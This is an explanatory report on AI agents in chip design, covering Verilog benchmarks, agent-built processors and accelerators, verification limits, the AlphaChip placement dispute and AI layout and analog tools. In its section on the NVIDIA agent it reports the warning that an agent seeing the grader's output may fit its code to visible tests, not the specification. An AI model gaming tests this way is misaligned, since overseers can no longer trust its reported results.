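CVDP was still difficult in March 2026. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) found that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 58.6% of the problems meant to be answered in one pass and about 48% of those meant for agents. When the model had tools and a basic harness, it did worse on the agent problems than when it answered in one pass, and clearer step-by-step instructions only made up the loss. With those instructions, it ran a simulation in 64% of its successful attempts and 41% of its failed ones.

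Newer models have nearly solved the older tests. Wu and colleagues gave models tools and up to 60 turns per task, and corrected inconsistent specifications in three existing benchmarks. They also wrote 60 harder tasks, called BEHAVE-Eval. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing whole projects, such as processors and network controllers, from their specifications.

| Test | Best score | Model | Published |
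|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 99.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra | September 2026 |
| CVDP, specification to RTL | 95.7% | GPT-5.6 Terra | September 2026 |
| BEHAVE-Eval | 88.3% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 |
| RTL-BenchLS, single modules | 74.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, later revised |
| RTL-BenchLS, whole projects | 21.7% of test points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2026, later revised |

The models had only one attempt at each single module in RTL-BenchLS, which partly explains the lower score. For whole projects, agents could use tools for 30 to 60 minutes. The score counts the parts of a project that pass their tests, because many models almost never got a whole project right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8%, about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

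One published result looks much better than all of these. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.3 scored 100% on nine categories of CVDP and on three other benchmarks. However, the agent could read the grader's output after every attempt, and it needed up to 82 rounds. Yu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, warn that an agent with this much information may fit its code to the visible tests instead of the specification, and they recommend hidden tests for the final score.

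*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such hidden tests to evaluate agents building hardware that runs small language models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, on an FPGA. Agents could debug their designs with public tests, but a design also had to pass the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 61.2% of its attempts accepted, and Fable 5.1 was last of four, with 48.3%. Agents did better when they could adapt a working accelerator. When they had to build a full-size one from little more than its interfaces, graders accepted only 26 to 40% of attempts, depending on the task.

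The feedback mattered more than the choice among these four agents. On three of the tasks, agents succeeded in 144 of 384 attempts when the public tests identified only wrong outputs, and in 295 of 384 when the tests also identified the first wrong value stored inside the circuit. The extra detail also cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 to 6.5 hours. Better debugging tools could therefore improve results even without better models.

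### Can agents write good tests?

Coverage is a common measure of a testbench. Line coverage, the simplest kind, is the share of the design's lines that run during the test. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra got 99.4% of the VerilogEval designs right, but its testbenches covered an average of only 71.0% of the lines. On the harder BEHAVE-Eval tasks, they averaged 95.7%. Both averages count a missing or broken testbench as zero.

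A testbench can run every line of the timer without checking the wake signal, so high coverage does not guarantee a good test. In the NVIDIA study, the agent had much more trouble writing these checks than choosing inputs. After the first round, it had passed 47.8% of the tasks that asked for inputs but only 3.8% of those that asked for checks. It eventually passed them all, with the same access to the grader's output.

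### A processor in 12 hours

Verkor, a chip design startup, has published the best-documented attempt to have an agent design a whole processor. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word brief and let it work for 12 hours without further human input. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, then ran the open-source OpenROAD tools to produce a GDSII layout.

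The short brief asked for a processor that runs the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open instruction set, plus multiplication. It specified five pipeline stages, the connections to memory, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent had the RISC-V manuals, and its reference model was Spike, an established RISC-V simulator.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then built and tested each module separately. After joining the modules, it ran test programs on both its design and Spike and compared the results. One comparison failed at the third register write. Spike wrote 0x3224 to register 2, but the agent's design wrote 0x300c to register 5.

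The agent wrote a Python script to search the recorded signals and found the cause. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one. When the current instruction is a jump, the processor has to discard the one it has already fetched. This processor executed it instead. The agent identified the faulty logic and proposed a correction.

Once the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports to make the design faster. It built several complete versions, including some that lost one cycle at a branch and some that lost two. The best one met its timing requirements at 1.48 GHz, a little below the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard processor test. Krishna and colleagues compare that performance with a 2011 Intel Celeron's.

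The speed figure comes from software analysis, since nobody has made the chip. The layout uses ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers. Krishna and colleagues call the processor "Linux-capable", but the tests they describe run small programs such as CoreMark, not an operating system. Even so, this demonstration comes close to the third rung of the automation ladder, where AI completes a stage from a specification.

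The agent still made mistakes that an experienced designer would probably avoid. It sometimes treated Verilog like ordinary sequential code, and once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. When a design missed its timing target, the agent tried a major redesign before looking for a simpler cause. Its results also depended heavily on the brief. When the brief didn't limit cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

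### An accelerator in 80 hours

In May 2026, the same team reported on a new version built with models released that April. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four designs. The largest is VerTQ, an accelerator that implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model stores about the text it has already processed. The agent worked on VerTQ for about 80 hours.

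People gave the agent a one-page brief, the TurboQuant publications and an existing software version. In the brief, they specified the FPGA, a 125 MHz clock rate, the number formats and the AI model for the demonstration. They also suggested placing VerTQ in front of the memory and told the agent to leave out all error handling. The agent worked out the architecture and the detailed specification, which its predecessor could not do reliably.

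The full version of VerTQ has 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units and eight copies of the part that processes stored text. Krishna and colleagues estimate it would take up 5.7 mm² in a 16-nanometre process. They give exact FPGA resource figures only for a smaller version with one copy. The agent mapped the design to the FPGA with the manufacturer's software, but the team describes testing it only in simulation, not on a physical board.

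Those simulations were limited. The agent tested each module against Python code and ran the whole system with data from all 36 layers of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. But the team had too few servers, so the whole-system test covered only 64 tokens of text. Krishna and colleagues mention 32,000 tokens as an example of a larger test. A fault that appears only with long texts could have gone unnoticed.

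Rounding made verification harder. VerTQ uses less precise numbers than the reference software in some places, so small differences are normal, but any of them could also indicate a bug. The agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were harmless, but one led the agent to a faulty unit for calculating exponentials, which it replaced.

Designing VerTQ took 12 times as many tokens as designing the first processor, and 6.7 times as long. Krishna and colleagues do not give the cost in dollars. Verification and meeting the timing target used the most tokens, and these are also expensive stages for human teams.

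The new version sometimes set its clock target too high, or proposed complicated RTL changes when a small change to a layout script would have been enough. It could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code to answer a simple question. The main bottleneck was human review, because the agent produced work faster than people could check it.

### Did the agent already know the answer?

Some people in the industry objected that the models behind Design Conductor had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in their training data. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their second report, though they call it "specious". They also say that, to their knowledge, no hardware version of TurboQuant was available when they built VerTQ.

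The objection is reasonable for the first processor. Five-stage RISC-V designs are common in textbooks and public code, so building one is weak evidence that an agent can design something new. But familiarity with similar code cannot be the whole explanation. The projects in RTL-BenchLS also come from public repositories, and agents passed only about a fifth of the test points, although they had much less time than Design Conductor.

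VerTQ is better evidence that an agent can go beyond known designs. If no complete TurboQuant accelerator existed, the agent could not have copied one, though it had working software and could draw on published designs for many of the building blocks, as human engineers do. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, calls VerTQ the most direct example of agents designing AI hardware, but adds that there are still few tests of this ability.

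### Other processors, and how close they are to silicon

A result similar to Design Conductor's first can be achieved without Verkor's private software. In May 2026, Kai-Chieh Hsu, an independent researcher, used Claude Sonnet on a single workstation to build a similar five-stage processor. Hsu reports speeds of 1.50 to 1.55 GHz in the same research process (*From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, 2026). Four runs, which included simpler versions of the processor, took a total of 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens on a $200-a-month subscription. Every design passed all 40 standard RISC-V tests. The task was somewhat easier than Verkor's because Hsu's processor lacks the multiplication instructions in Verkor's brief.

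*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), a University of Tokyo study, describes a much more advanced processor made with more human guidance. Agents turned a simple core into one that can handle three instructions at a time and run them out of order. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions and approved the work, while the agents did the detailed design, coding and testing.

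The final processor ran on a real FPGA at 130 MHz and scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz. It scored 12% higher than the published result for NaxRiscv, an open-source design, but used more than twice as many of the FPGA's logic elements. The comparison is rough because the two designs used different memory and compiler settings.

Running the design on an FPGA board revealed a fault that a short simulation had missed. One change made the processor faster in a test of 10 CoreMark rounds, but about 10% slower over 8,000 rounds. From round 238 onward, a circuit that predicts when to delay reading from memory got stuck in a slow state. A full simulation took almost four hours, while the FPGA test took about 25 minutes, including the time to prepare the design for the board.

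Several projects have reached silicon or come close to it, with different amounts of human work:

- ChatCPU, a design system from 2024, reported the tape-out of a RISC-V processor, according to Itoh and Kadomoto.
- *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven designs submitted for manufacture in a 130-nanometre process, some of them based on RISC-V. Students made two with the help of a language model, and mentors and professional engineers finalised the other nine. The project does not count this as autonomous design.
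- In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip. Its engineers led that project. The models also designed a RISC-V core from a specification.
- Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. It runs on an FPGA, and Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

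Tests can also overstate a new processor's advantage when they include programs used to tune its design. In November 2026, a startup announced Frostbite, a processor architecture designed by agents. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional simple core in tests before manufacture. People had picked 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, which is still large and is a fairer estimate of Frostbite's advantage on unfamiliar programs.

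### Why tests cannot prove a design correct

One of the other Design Conductor 2.0 designs is a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers. The agent tested it with 918,000 sets of inputs, which sounds thorough. But each input can take 2³² values, so for addition alone there are

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input pairs.

The agent therefore tried about one pair in 20 trillion. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

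Suppose the unit fails only when both inputs are identical. Two random inputs have a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so 918,000 random tests would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. Engineers therefore add special cases by hand, such as subtracting a number from itself. Design Conductor added such cases too, but this method finds a fault only if an engineer or a model has included a case that triggers it.

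Circuits with memory are harder still, because their output also depends on earlier inputs. *AIChipBench* gives an example in which a circuit stores a result while the next module is busy, then stores it again by mistake. The stored data is wrong from the second step, but the chosen word stays correct until the sixth, so the design would pass a test that checked only the first five words.

Wang, Li and colleagues measured how often such faults survive. In the main tests, 148 designs passed every public test but failed the final assessment. The researchers also ran 69 designs that had passed the final assessment on 32 new sequences each. The designs handled about 96% of the sequences correctly within the required 32 steps, but 45 of the 69 failed at least one. Most failures involved a reset during operation, a memory delay or a start from a later position, not just new input data.

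### Proving it instead

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a circuit's behavior for every possible input. In equivalence checking, a solver searches for an input that makes two circuits give different outputs. If it can show that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. For an ordinary integer adder, this usually takes seconds, because the solver analyzes the logic instead of trying every pair of numbers.

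Engineers can also prove a single property, such as "after a reset, the timer's count never exceeds 59". The proof has two steps:

1. After a reset, the count is 0, so the property holds.
2. Suppose the count is at most 59 now. If it is exactly 59, the next value is 0. If it is lower, the next value is one higher, which is still at most 59.

The property therefore holds however long the chip runs. If the code has 60 instead of 59, the second step fails, and the solver can return a sequence of inputs that leads to the error.

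Larger designs can overwhelm this method. A circuit with 300 one-bit registers has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the smaller version of VerTQ has 247,022 such registers. Solvers can often avoid examining states one by one. When they can't, engineers may limit the proof to a certain number of cycles. A proof limited to 50 cycles would find nothing wrong with the timer that counts to 60. Wu and colleagues also note in their analysis that a failure that is impossible within the limit may still happen later.

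Equivalence checking also needs a second circuit that is known to be correct. *RTL-BenchLS* has one for each of its modules, so it can use formal tools to grade the answers. A new design such as VerTQ has none, but engineers can instead apply proofs to small, critical parts, as *AIChipBench* does with simplified versions of the accelerator's controller.

A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. A broken timer stuck at 0 would pass a check that it never exceeds 59. Agents can write these properties, and in the NVIDIA study they passed 79.1% of such tasks after the first round. But an agent that misunderstands the specification may prove the wrong property. An engineer who relies on a proof still has to check that the properties describe what the chip should do.

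## Can AI turn chip logic into a physical layout?

AI agents can lay out blocks of up to about 40,000 cells in a 28-nanometre process if experienced engineers have written scripts and instructions for them. Their layouts of larger blocks still break manufacturing rules. Google has used reinforcement learning to place large blocks on its commercial chips, but researchers dispute whether this works better than older methods that need much less computing power.

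### From netlist to layout

One test run by Li and colleagues shows how the stages build on one another. It used TinyRISCV, a small processor with 15,012 cells. The processor's clock ticks every 5 nanoseconds (ns), so every signal has to arrive within that time. Engineers watch the slack, the time left over on the slowest path. If the slack is negative, the chip is too slow for its clock.

1. **Floorplanning and power.** The agent made the core large enough for the cells to fill 65% of it, then added the power grid. At this point the tool did not know the lengths of the wires, and it estimated a slack of 1.362 ns.
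2. **Placement.** Once the cells had positions, the tool could estimate the wires between them. The slack fell to −0.014 ns.
3. **Clock tree.** The clock signal reaches different parts of the chip at slightly different times, which lowered the slack to −0.127 ns. Optimisation brought it back to 0.001 ns.
4. **Routing.** With real wires in place, the slack was 0.021 ns and the layout broke one manufacturing rule.
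5. **Late fixes.** The tool removed the violation and kept the slack.

By the end, the cells filled 72% of the core, because the tool had enlarged cells and added buffers (small amplifiers) to speed up slow paths. If the agent's floorplan had packed the core to 95% at the start, the tool would have had almost no room for these changes.

Macros, which are large blocks such as memories, limit the later stages even more. Suppose the storeroom sensor's chip has two memories, and the channel between them has room for 200 wires but 300 need to pass through. The other 100 have to go around, which makes them longer and slower. Fixing this after routing means moving a memory and redoing every stage that followed its placement.

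Conventional software performs most of the tasks in these stages. AI can help by placing the large blocks, searching for better tool settings, or writing the tools' scripts and reading their reports.

### How AlphaChip places large blocks

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2021) described a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that uses reinforcement learning to place large blocks. The paper's main claim was that in under six hours the system produced floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

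The system treats placement as a game. A neural network starts with an empty grid and puts down one block at a time. After the last block, a simpler algorithm spreads clusters of standard cells around them, and the network receives its only reward:

reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Wirelength is the estimated length of the connections, congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the cells are packed. In the paper, λ and γ are both 0.01. Software can calculate this reward quickly, whereas a full evaluation with EDA tools can take up to 72 hours, far too long for a network that learns from many attempts. But the formula leaves out timing and power, so it helps only if layouts that score well also turn out fast and power-efficient.

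The network can be trained on other chips first. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained it for 48 hours on up to 20 blocks, then ran it on each new block for up to six hours. They compared its layouts with those of human engineers on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The slowest path was faster in the network's layout on all five. However, the total delay across all paths that were too slow was larger than in the engineers' layouts on three blocks, and power use was higher on two. The network's layouts are therefore better described as comparable to the engineers' than as superior.

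### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because Google did not release the TPU blocks or all of the code. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which compared the method with human layouts, a commercial placer and several other algorithms. One of those algorithms was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that moves blocks at random. It keeps every change that improves the layout and some that make it worse, but it accepts fewer harmful changes as the search goes on.

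In *The False Dawn* (2023), chip design researcher Igor Markov combined that study with an unpublished one from inside Google and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and also slower. A later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

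Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method properly because it skipped the practice on other chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on older manufacturing processes. They also wrote that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored the unpublished study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They said a Google committee had rejected that study because its data did not support its conclusions.

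*Nature* began investigating the original paper in September 2023. Goldie and colleagues report that the investigation ended in their favour, and in September 2024 the journal published an addendum with more detail on the method. At the same time, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a network already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google recommends that users also train it on their own blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

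Goldie and colleagues also gave evidence from production. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in its Axion processor. Their use in these chips shows that the layouts were good enough for expensive products. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and to those of another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. But Google has not published the layouts, and its licences for the commercial tools forbid a public comparison.

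### What newer comparisons add

The San Diego group then repeated its tests in a way that answered most of Google's objections. For *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with results up to November 2025), the group started from Google's pre-trained network, gave it twice the recommended number of training rounds and added designs in 7-nanometre chip processes. It used 256 computing processes to collect training data, about half of Google's number, but cites Google's documentation as evidence that more would only speed up training.

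The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 large blocks, in a 7-nanometre research process. Slack is in picoseconds (ps), or thousandths of a nanosecond.

| Method | Total wire after routing | Slack on the slowest path | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | −201 ps | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | −120 ps | 10 hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 m | −111 ps | 39 minutes |
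| Human experts | 6.5 m | −89 ps | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip did better in some of the other tests. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, its layouts had a smaller total of timing violations than those from simulated annealing in six cases, but used more wire in seven. On the larger designs, human experts beat it in five of six cases. It also needed far more computing. For BlackParrot in an older process, Cheng and colleagues estimate 21,507 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial placer.

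The reward seems to be part of the problem. The human layout in the table scored clearly worse on AlphaChip's formula, even though it used less wire and its slowest path was faster. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good scores and measured how well the scores predicted the final chip. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the result was 0.40 for total wire and only 0.05 for the slowest path, so the reward barely predicts speed among good layouts.

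The new tests did resolve one suspicion in Google's favor, that AlphaChip owed part of its performance to a rough placement by a commercial tool. The 2023 study had found that starting from this placement reduced wire length by up to 10%, but removing it in the updated tests made very little difference.

AlphaChip may still work better inside Google, where engineers can train it on many earlier versions of similar blocks. Cheng and colleagues trained their own network on variants of a public design, but it did worse than Google's, and training sometimes failed when they used more varied examples. Kahng also has a stake in the dispute, as the senior author of RePlAce, one of the older programs that Google said it had beaten. Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public tests itself. On the evidence outsiders can check, AlphaChip has no general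 advantage over methods that need less computing power.

In 2026, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the startup Partcl held a contest for placing large blocks on a chip. According to *How team Archgen Ranked First*, the winning team's account, the contest ranked teams by an average of the same kind of estimated cost, so a win does not show that the finished chip would be faster.

Li and colleagues instead used a small vision-language model, which takes a picture of the layout as input. It proposed five arrangements per design and revised each up to five times using feedback from the tools. On four of five public designs, its timing was the best or close to the best among the automatic placers tested, and on the fifth it roughly matched the only alternative. Its layouts took up more area, and the comparison didn't include AlphaChip or human experts.

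### Searching for better tool settings

Conventional layout tools have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells and how many registers each branch of the clock tree should serve. Ten settings with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. If each run took an hour, trying them all would take more than a thousand years on one machine. An optimiser tries a few combinations and uses the results to choose the next ones. Synopsys sells an optimiser called DSO.ai, and Cadence sells one called Cerebrus.

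A general-purpose optimiser such as AutoTuner works only from the settings and the final result. *AgenticPD* (Ren, Cheng and colleagues, 2027; preprint July 2026) uses language models that are also given information from each stage. One model decides which earlier result to return to and which stage to change, and others choose the new settings. If the floorplan and placement are good, the system keeps them and repeats only the clock tree and routing. About 72% of its decisions reused earlier work in this way.

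On an image-compression circuit, the system found a promising combination, then lowered the share of the core that cells fill from 45% to 44%. This changed every later stage and made the timing worse, although a little more room should have been harmless. The system went back to the first floorplan and adjusted the clock tree instead, which produced its best result.

Ren and colleagues gave each optimiser 20 trials per design. The table shows the clock speed, in megahertz, that each layout could reach. "Default" means the standard OpenROAD settings.

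| Design and process | Default | AutoTuner | ORFS-Agent | AgenticPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 130 nm | 207 | 229 | 228 | 237 |
| RISC-V core, 130 nm | 94 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| Image compression, 130 nm | 175 | 175 | 175 | 177 |
| Encryption, 7 nm research process | 2,285 | 2,255 | 2,286 | 2,313 |
| RISC-V core, 7 nm research process | 756 | 757 | 755 | 761 |
| Image compression, 7 nm research process | 1,101 | 1,099 | 1,112 | 1,177 |

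AgenticPD was the fastest on all six designs, but only two of its gains over the default were large, at 14% and 7%. The other four were between 0.7% and 1.5%. It also met the target clock speed on only those two designs. Twenty trials is not many for AutoTuner, which starts without any information about the tools and might catch up with more. All the designs were small, with at most about 54,000 cells.

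The search is practical partly because the system skips detailed routing, the slowest step, for every layout but the winner. That step took a median of 38 to 75 minutes per trial, so Ren and colleagues judged each trial by an estimate made just before it. In the 130-nanometre tests, this estimate ranked the layouts almost as the final result did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.93. A score calculated this late in the flow takes longer to obtain than AlphaChip's reward but predicts the finished chip much better, though Cheng and colleagues used a different measure of agreement when they tested that reward.

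### What agents know about layout tools

PDAGENT-BENCH, the test by Li and colleagues, contains 353 problems: 133 questions about concepts, reports, timing and the causes of faults; 210 tasks that require a script for a commercial tool; and ten complete layouts. The researchers tested 11 models on the questions and scripts and published the results in June 2026.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
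|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Understanding reports | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Finding the cause of a fault | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Scripts for late fixes | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Layout scripts, Synopsys tool | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| Layout scripts, Cadence tool | 42.2% | 36.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the written answers. Three senior engineers who graded many of the same answers were usually a few points stricter.

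When models lost points on scripts, it was mostly because of small errors. GPT-5.5 failed 52 of the 90 Cadence tasks, but in 48 of those failures it had chosen essentially the right commands and got an option, a value or a step wrong. For example, it wrote `-report_dir` where the tool expects `-outDir`. A person who knows the tool would spot this mistake at once, but in an automatic run it can stop the whole layout.

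Companies rarely publish scripts for commercial tools, so models have seen few of them in training. In November 2026, *OpenLayout*, from the same research group, measured how much extra information helps. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro either passages from manuals and guidebooks or "skills", which are scripts, tuning advice and debugging guides based on the experience of senior engineers. The table shows how often the model wrote a correct script on its first attempt for Cadence's and Synopsys's layout tools.

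| Help given to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cadence tool | Synopsys tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Manuals and guidebooks | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Skills from engineers | 80.0% | 84.1% |

Part of the last gain may come from overlap between the tasks and the skills, which both draw on expert scripts for the same kind of work. The model scored 63.6% on timing analysis questions with or without the skills. These questions depend more on calculation than on exact command names.

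### Ten complete layouts

For the full layouts, Li and colleagues gave their agent the skills, a netlist and a target clock speed. It used Cadence's layout tool and TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Several copies of the model shared the work of planning, running the tool, reading its logs, finding faults and adjusting settings.

| Design | Cells | Final slack | Rule violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
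| Elevator controller | 176 | 0.622 ns | 0 |
| 16-bit multiplier | 342 | 0.251 ns | 0 |
| Serial port controller | 368 | −0.090 ns | 0 |
| TinyRISCV processor | 15,012 | 0.021 ns | 0 |
| AES-256 encryption | 15,516 | 0.119 ns | 0 |
| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | 5.530 ns | 0 |
| Systolic array (matrix arithmetic) | 41,198 | 0.002 ns | 0 |
| NVDLA AI accelerator, small | 270,072 | 0.002 ns | 19 |
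| Open910 processor | 754,981 | 0.008 ns | 125 |
| NVDLA AI accelerator, large | 1,478,865 | 0.021 ns | 85 |

Six of the ten layouts met their timing target without any rule violations. The three designs with more than 270,000 cells were the only ones that still had violations. The agent removed all 303 violations that routing had left in the encryption circuit, but only 157 of 242 in the large accelerator. Some repairs require someone to inspect the layout on the screen, which the agent could not do. The serial port controller missed its timing target despite having only 368 cells, perhaps because they filled 85% of the core and left little room for repairs.

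Without the skills, the agent failed during setup or floorplanning. When it had manuals and guidebooks instead, setup failed for seven of the ten designs, and none of them got a sound power grid. The agent could also run the engineers' reference scripts directly, so its success was partly due to their work. The skills are specific to one tool and one process, so a company that changed either would need new ones.

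*OpenLayout* reports the same figures as Li and colleagues for every stage of all ten designs, so it adds no independent evidence about complete layouts. They attribute the runs to GPT-5-mini, while *OpenLayout* attributes them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear which model produced the layouts. All the layouts in *OpenLayout* use the 28-nanometre process, which dates from around 2011, although the paper describes its tests as covering advanced processes. Neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

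### Similar progress at very different cost

Even a small processor can be difficult for AI agents to lay out in commercial tools. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (July 2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues asked agents to take PicoRV32, a compact RISC-V core, from RTL to a finished layout. They reported results for three kinds of agent and four models, with two timing targets.

Skills helped the agents understand individual tasks but did not ensure that they finished the layout. Agents that got about equally far differed by up to 141 times in cost efficiency, which relates design quality to running time and expense. A company that compared agents only by their results could therefore choose a much less cost-efficient one.

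Many failures came from the connection between agent and tool. A command may work in one version of the software and fail in another, or work when an engineer types it but not in a script. Li and colleagues had less trouble with this, and their scripts also worked in versions of the tools from 2018 and 2020. They had prepared their skills for those tools, which probably explains much of the difference. Deng and colleagues recommend more structured interfaces between agents and tools, and a lasting record of the design that the agent can consult.

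Open-source tools make small processors easier to lay out. Hsu's agent produced layouts without rule violations for two simple cores in a 130-nanometre process. Like Design Conductor, it used OpenROAD. OpenROAD comes with public scripts for the whole flow, so an agent can start from a working example and change the settings.

### Are the layouts as good as an engineer's?

None of these agent studies compares a complete layout with an expert's layout of the same design, so they do not show that agents match experts on power, performance and area. Meeting a timing target is weaker evidence, because the target may be easy. The Ethernet controller's target was 10 ns per clock cycle, and its layout met that with 5.53 ns to spare. An engineer might have used that margin to make the circuit smaller or save power.

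The agents also skipped a check that a chip must pass before tape-out, because their system could not yet compare the finished layout with the netlist. Without this comparison, a layout could meet its timing target and follow every manufacturing rule but still contain a wire that joins the wrong gates.

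## Can AI design analog and radio-frequency circuits?

AI agents can now design many analog circuits that meet their specifications in simulation, and have taken a few as far as a checked layout. The strongest recent results on amplifiers and data converters come only from simulation. Algorithms that search for radio-frequency structures have gone further, with some of their designs manufactured.

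### Why analog circuits resisted automation

A digital gate only has to tell a high voltage from a low one, so small errors do no harm. An analog circuit handles continuous voltages, and any error changes the result. Suppose the storeroom sensor's humidity element produces a voltage too small to measure directly. A two-stage amplifier can enlarge it. Each stage has a transconductance g, which is the change in output current per volt of input, and an output resistance R. A capacitor C between the stages keeps the amplifier stable. Roughly:

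gain = g₁R₁ × g₂R₂

bandwidth = g₁ / (2πC)

power = supply voltage × (I₁ + I₂)

Here bandwidth means the frequency at which the gain falls to 1, and I₁ and I₂ are the currents of the two stages. The noise power of the first stage is roughly proportional to 1/g₁.

With g₁ at 1 microamp per volt and C at 2 picofarads, the bandwidth is about 80 kHz. If the amplifier is too noisy, the engineer can double the width and current of the first stage's transistors, which doubles g₁. This halves the noise power and raises the bandwidth to 160 kHz, but the amplifier uses more current and comes closer to oscillating. If the second stage starts to lag at 200 kHz, the phase margin, the usual measure of stability, falls from about 68 to 51 degrees, below a common target of 60. The engineer can restore the margin with more current in the second stage or with a larger capacitor, which reduces the bandwidth.

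Digital layout tools work with standard cells whose behaviour is already known. Analog designers have no equally general library and size most transistors for a particular job, although *Row-Based Layout Synthesis for Analog Circuits Using Height-Quantized Primitives* (2026) tries to give analog layouts a similar regularity. Layout also changes how an analog circuit behaves. The factors listed in *AnalogMaster* (2026) are device positions, temperature differences across the chip, wiring symmetry, and parasitics, which are the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires.

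### Choosing the sizes

Sizing means choosing the dimensions of the devices in a fixed circuit. As with layout tool settings, there are far too many combinations to simulate them all.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict how well untested sizes will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then simulates a candidate with a good or very uncertain prediction and updates the model. Reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network on many circuits so that it can apply what it has learned to a new one.

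*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on 35 amplifier circuits. In each turn, the model reads the circuit, the targets and the latest simulation results, then proposes changes such as a wider transistor. The reward gives credit for low power only if the gain is positive, because a circuit that does not amplify can use very little power.

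The table shows how often each method met all four targets (gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin) within 5%. The language models had eight turns per task. Bayesian optimisation had 192 simulations per amplifier, to match SLIC's total budget.

| Method | 35 training amplifiers | 6 new amplifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 61.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| SLIC | 87.1% | 70.6% |
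| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 86.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did best, especially on the new amplifiers. But factories keep their transistor models confidential, and many companies may not send them to an outside AI service. SLIC is small enough to run on a company's own computers.

SLIC's success rate on the new amplifiers fell from 70.6% to 49.9% when Xu and colleagues replaced the public transistor models with commercial ones from the chipmaker TSMC for the same 65-nanometre generation. They had set the targets using the public models, so some targets may have been impossible to meet with TSMC's models. Neither test included a noise target.

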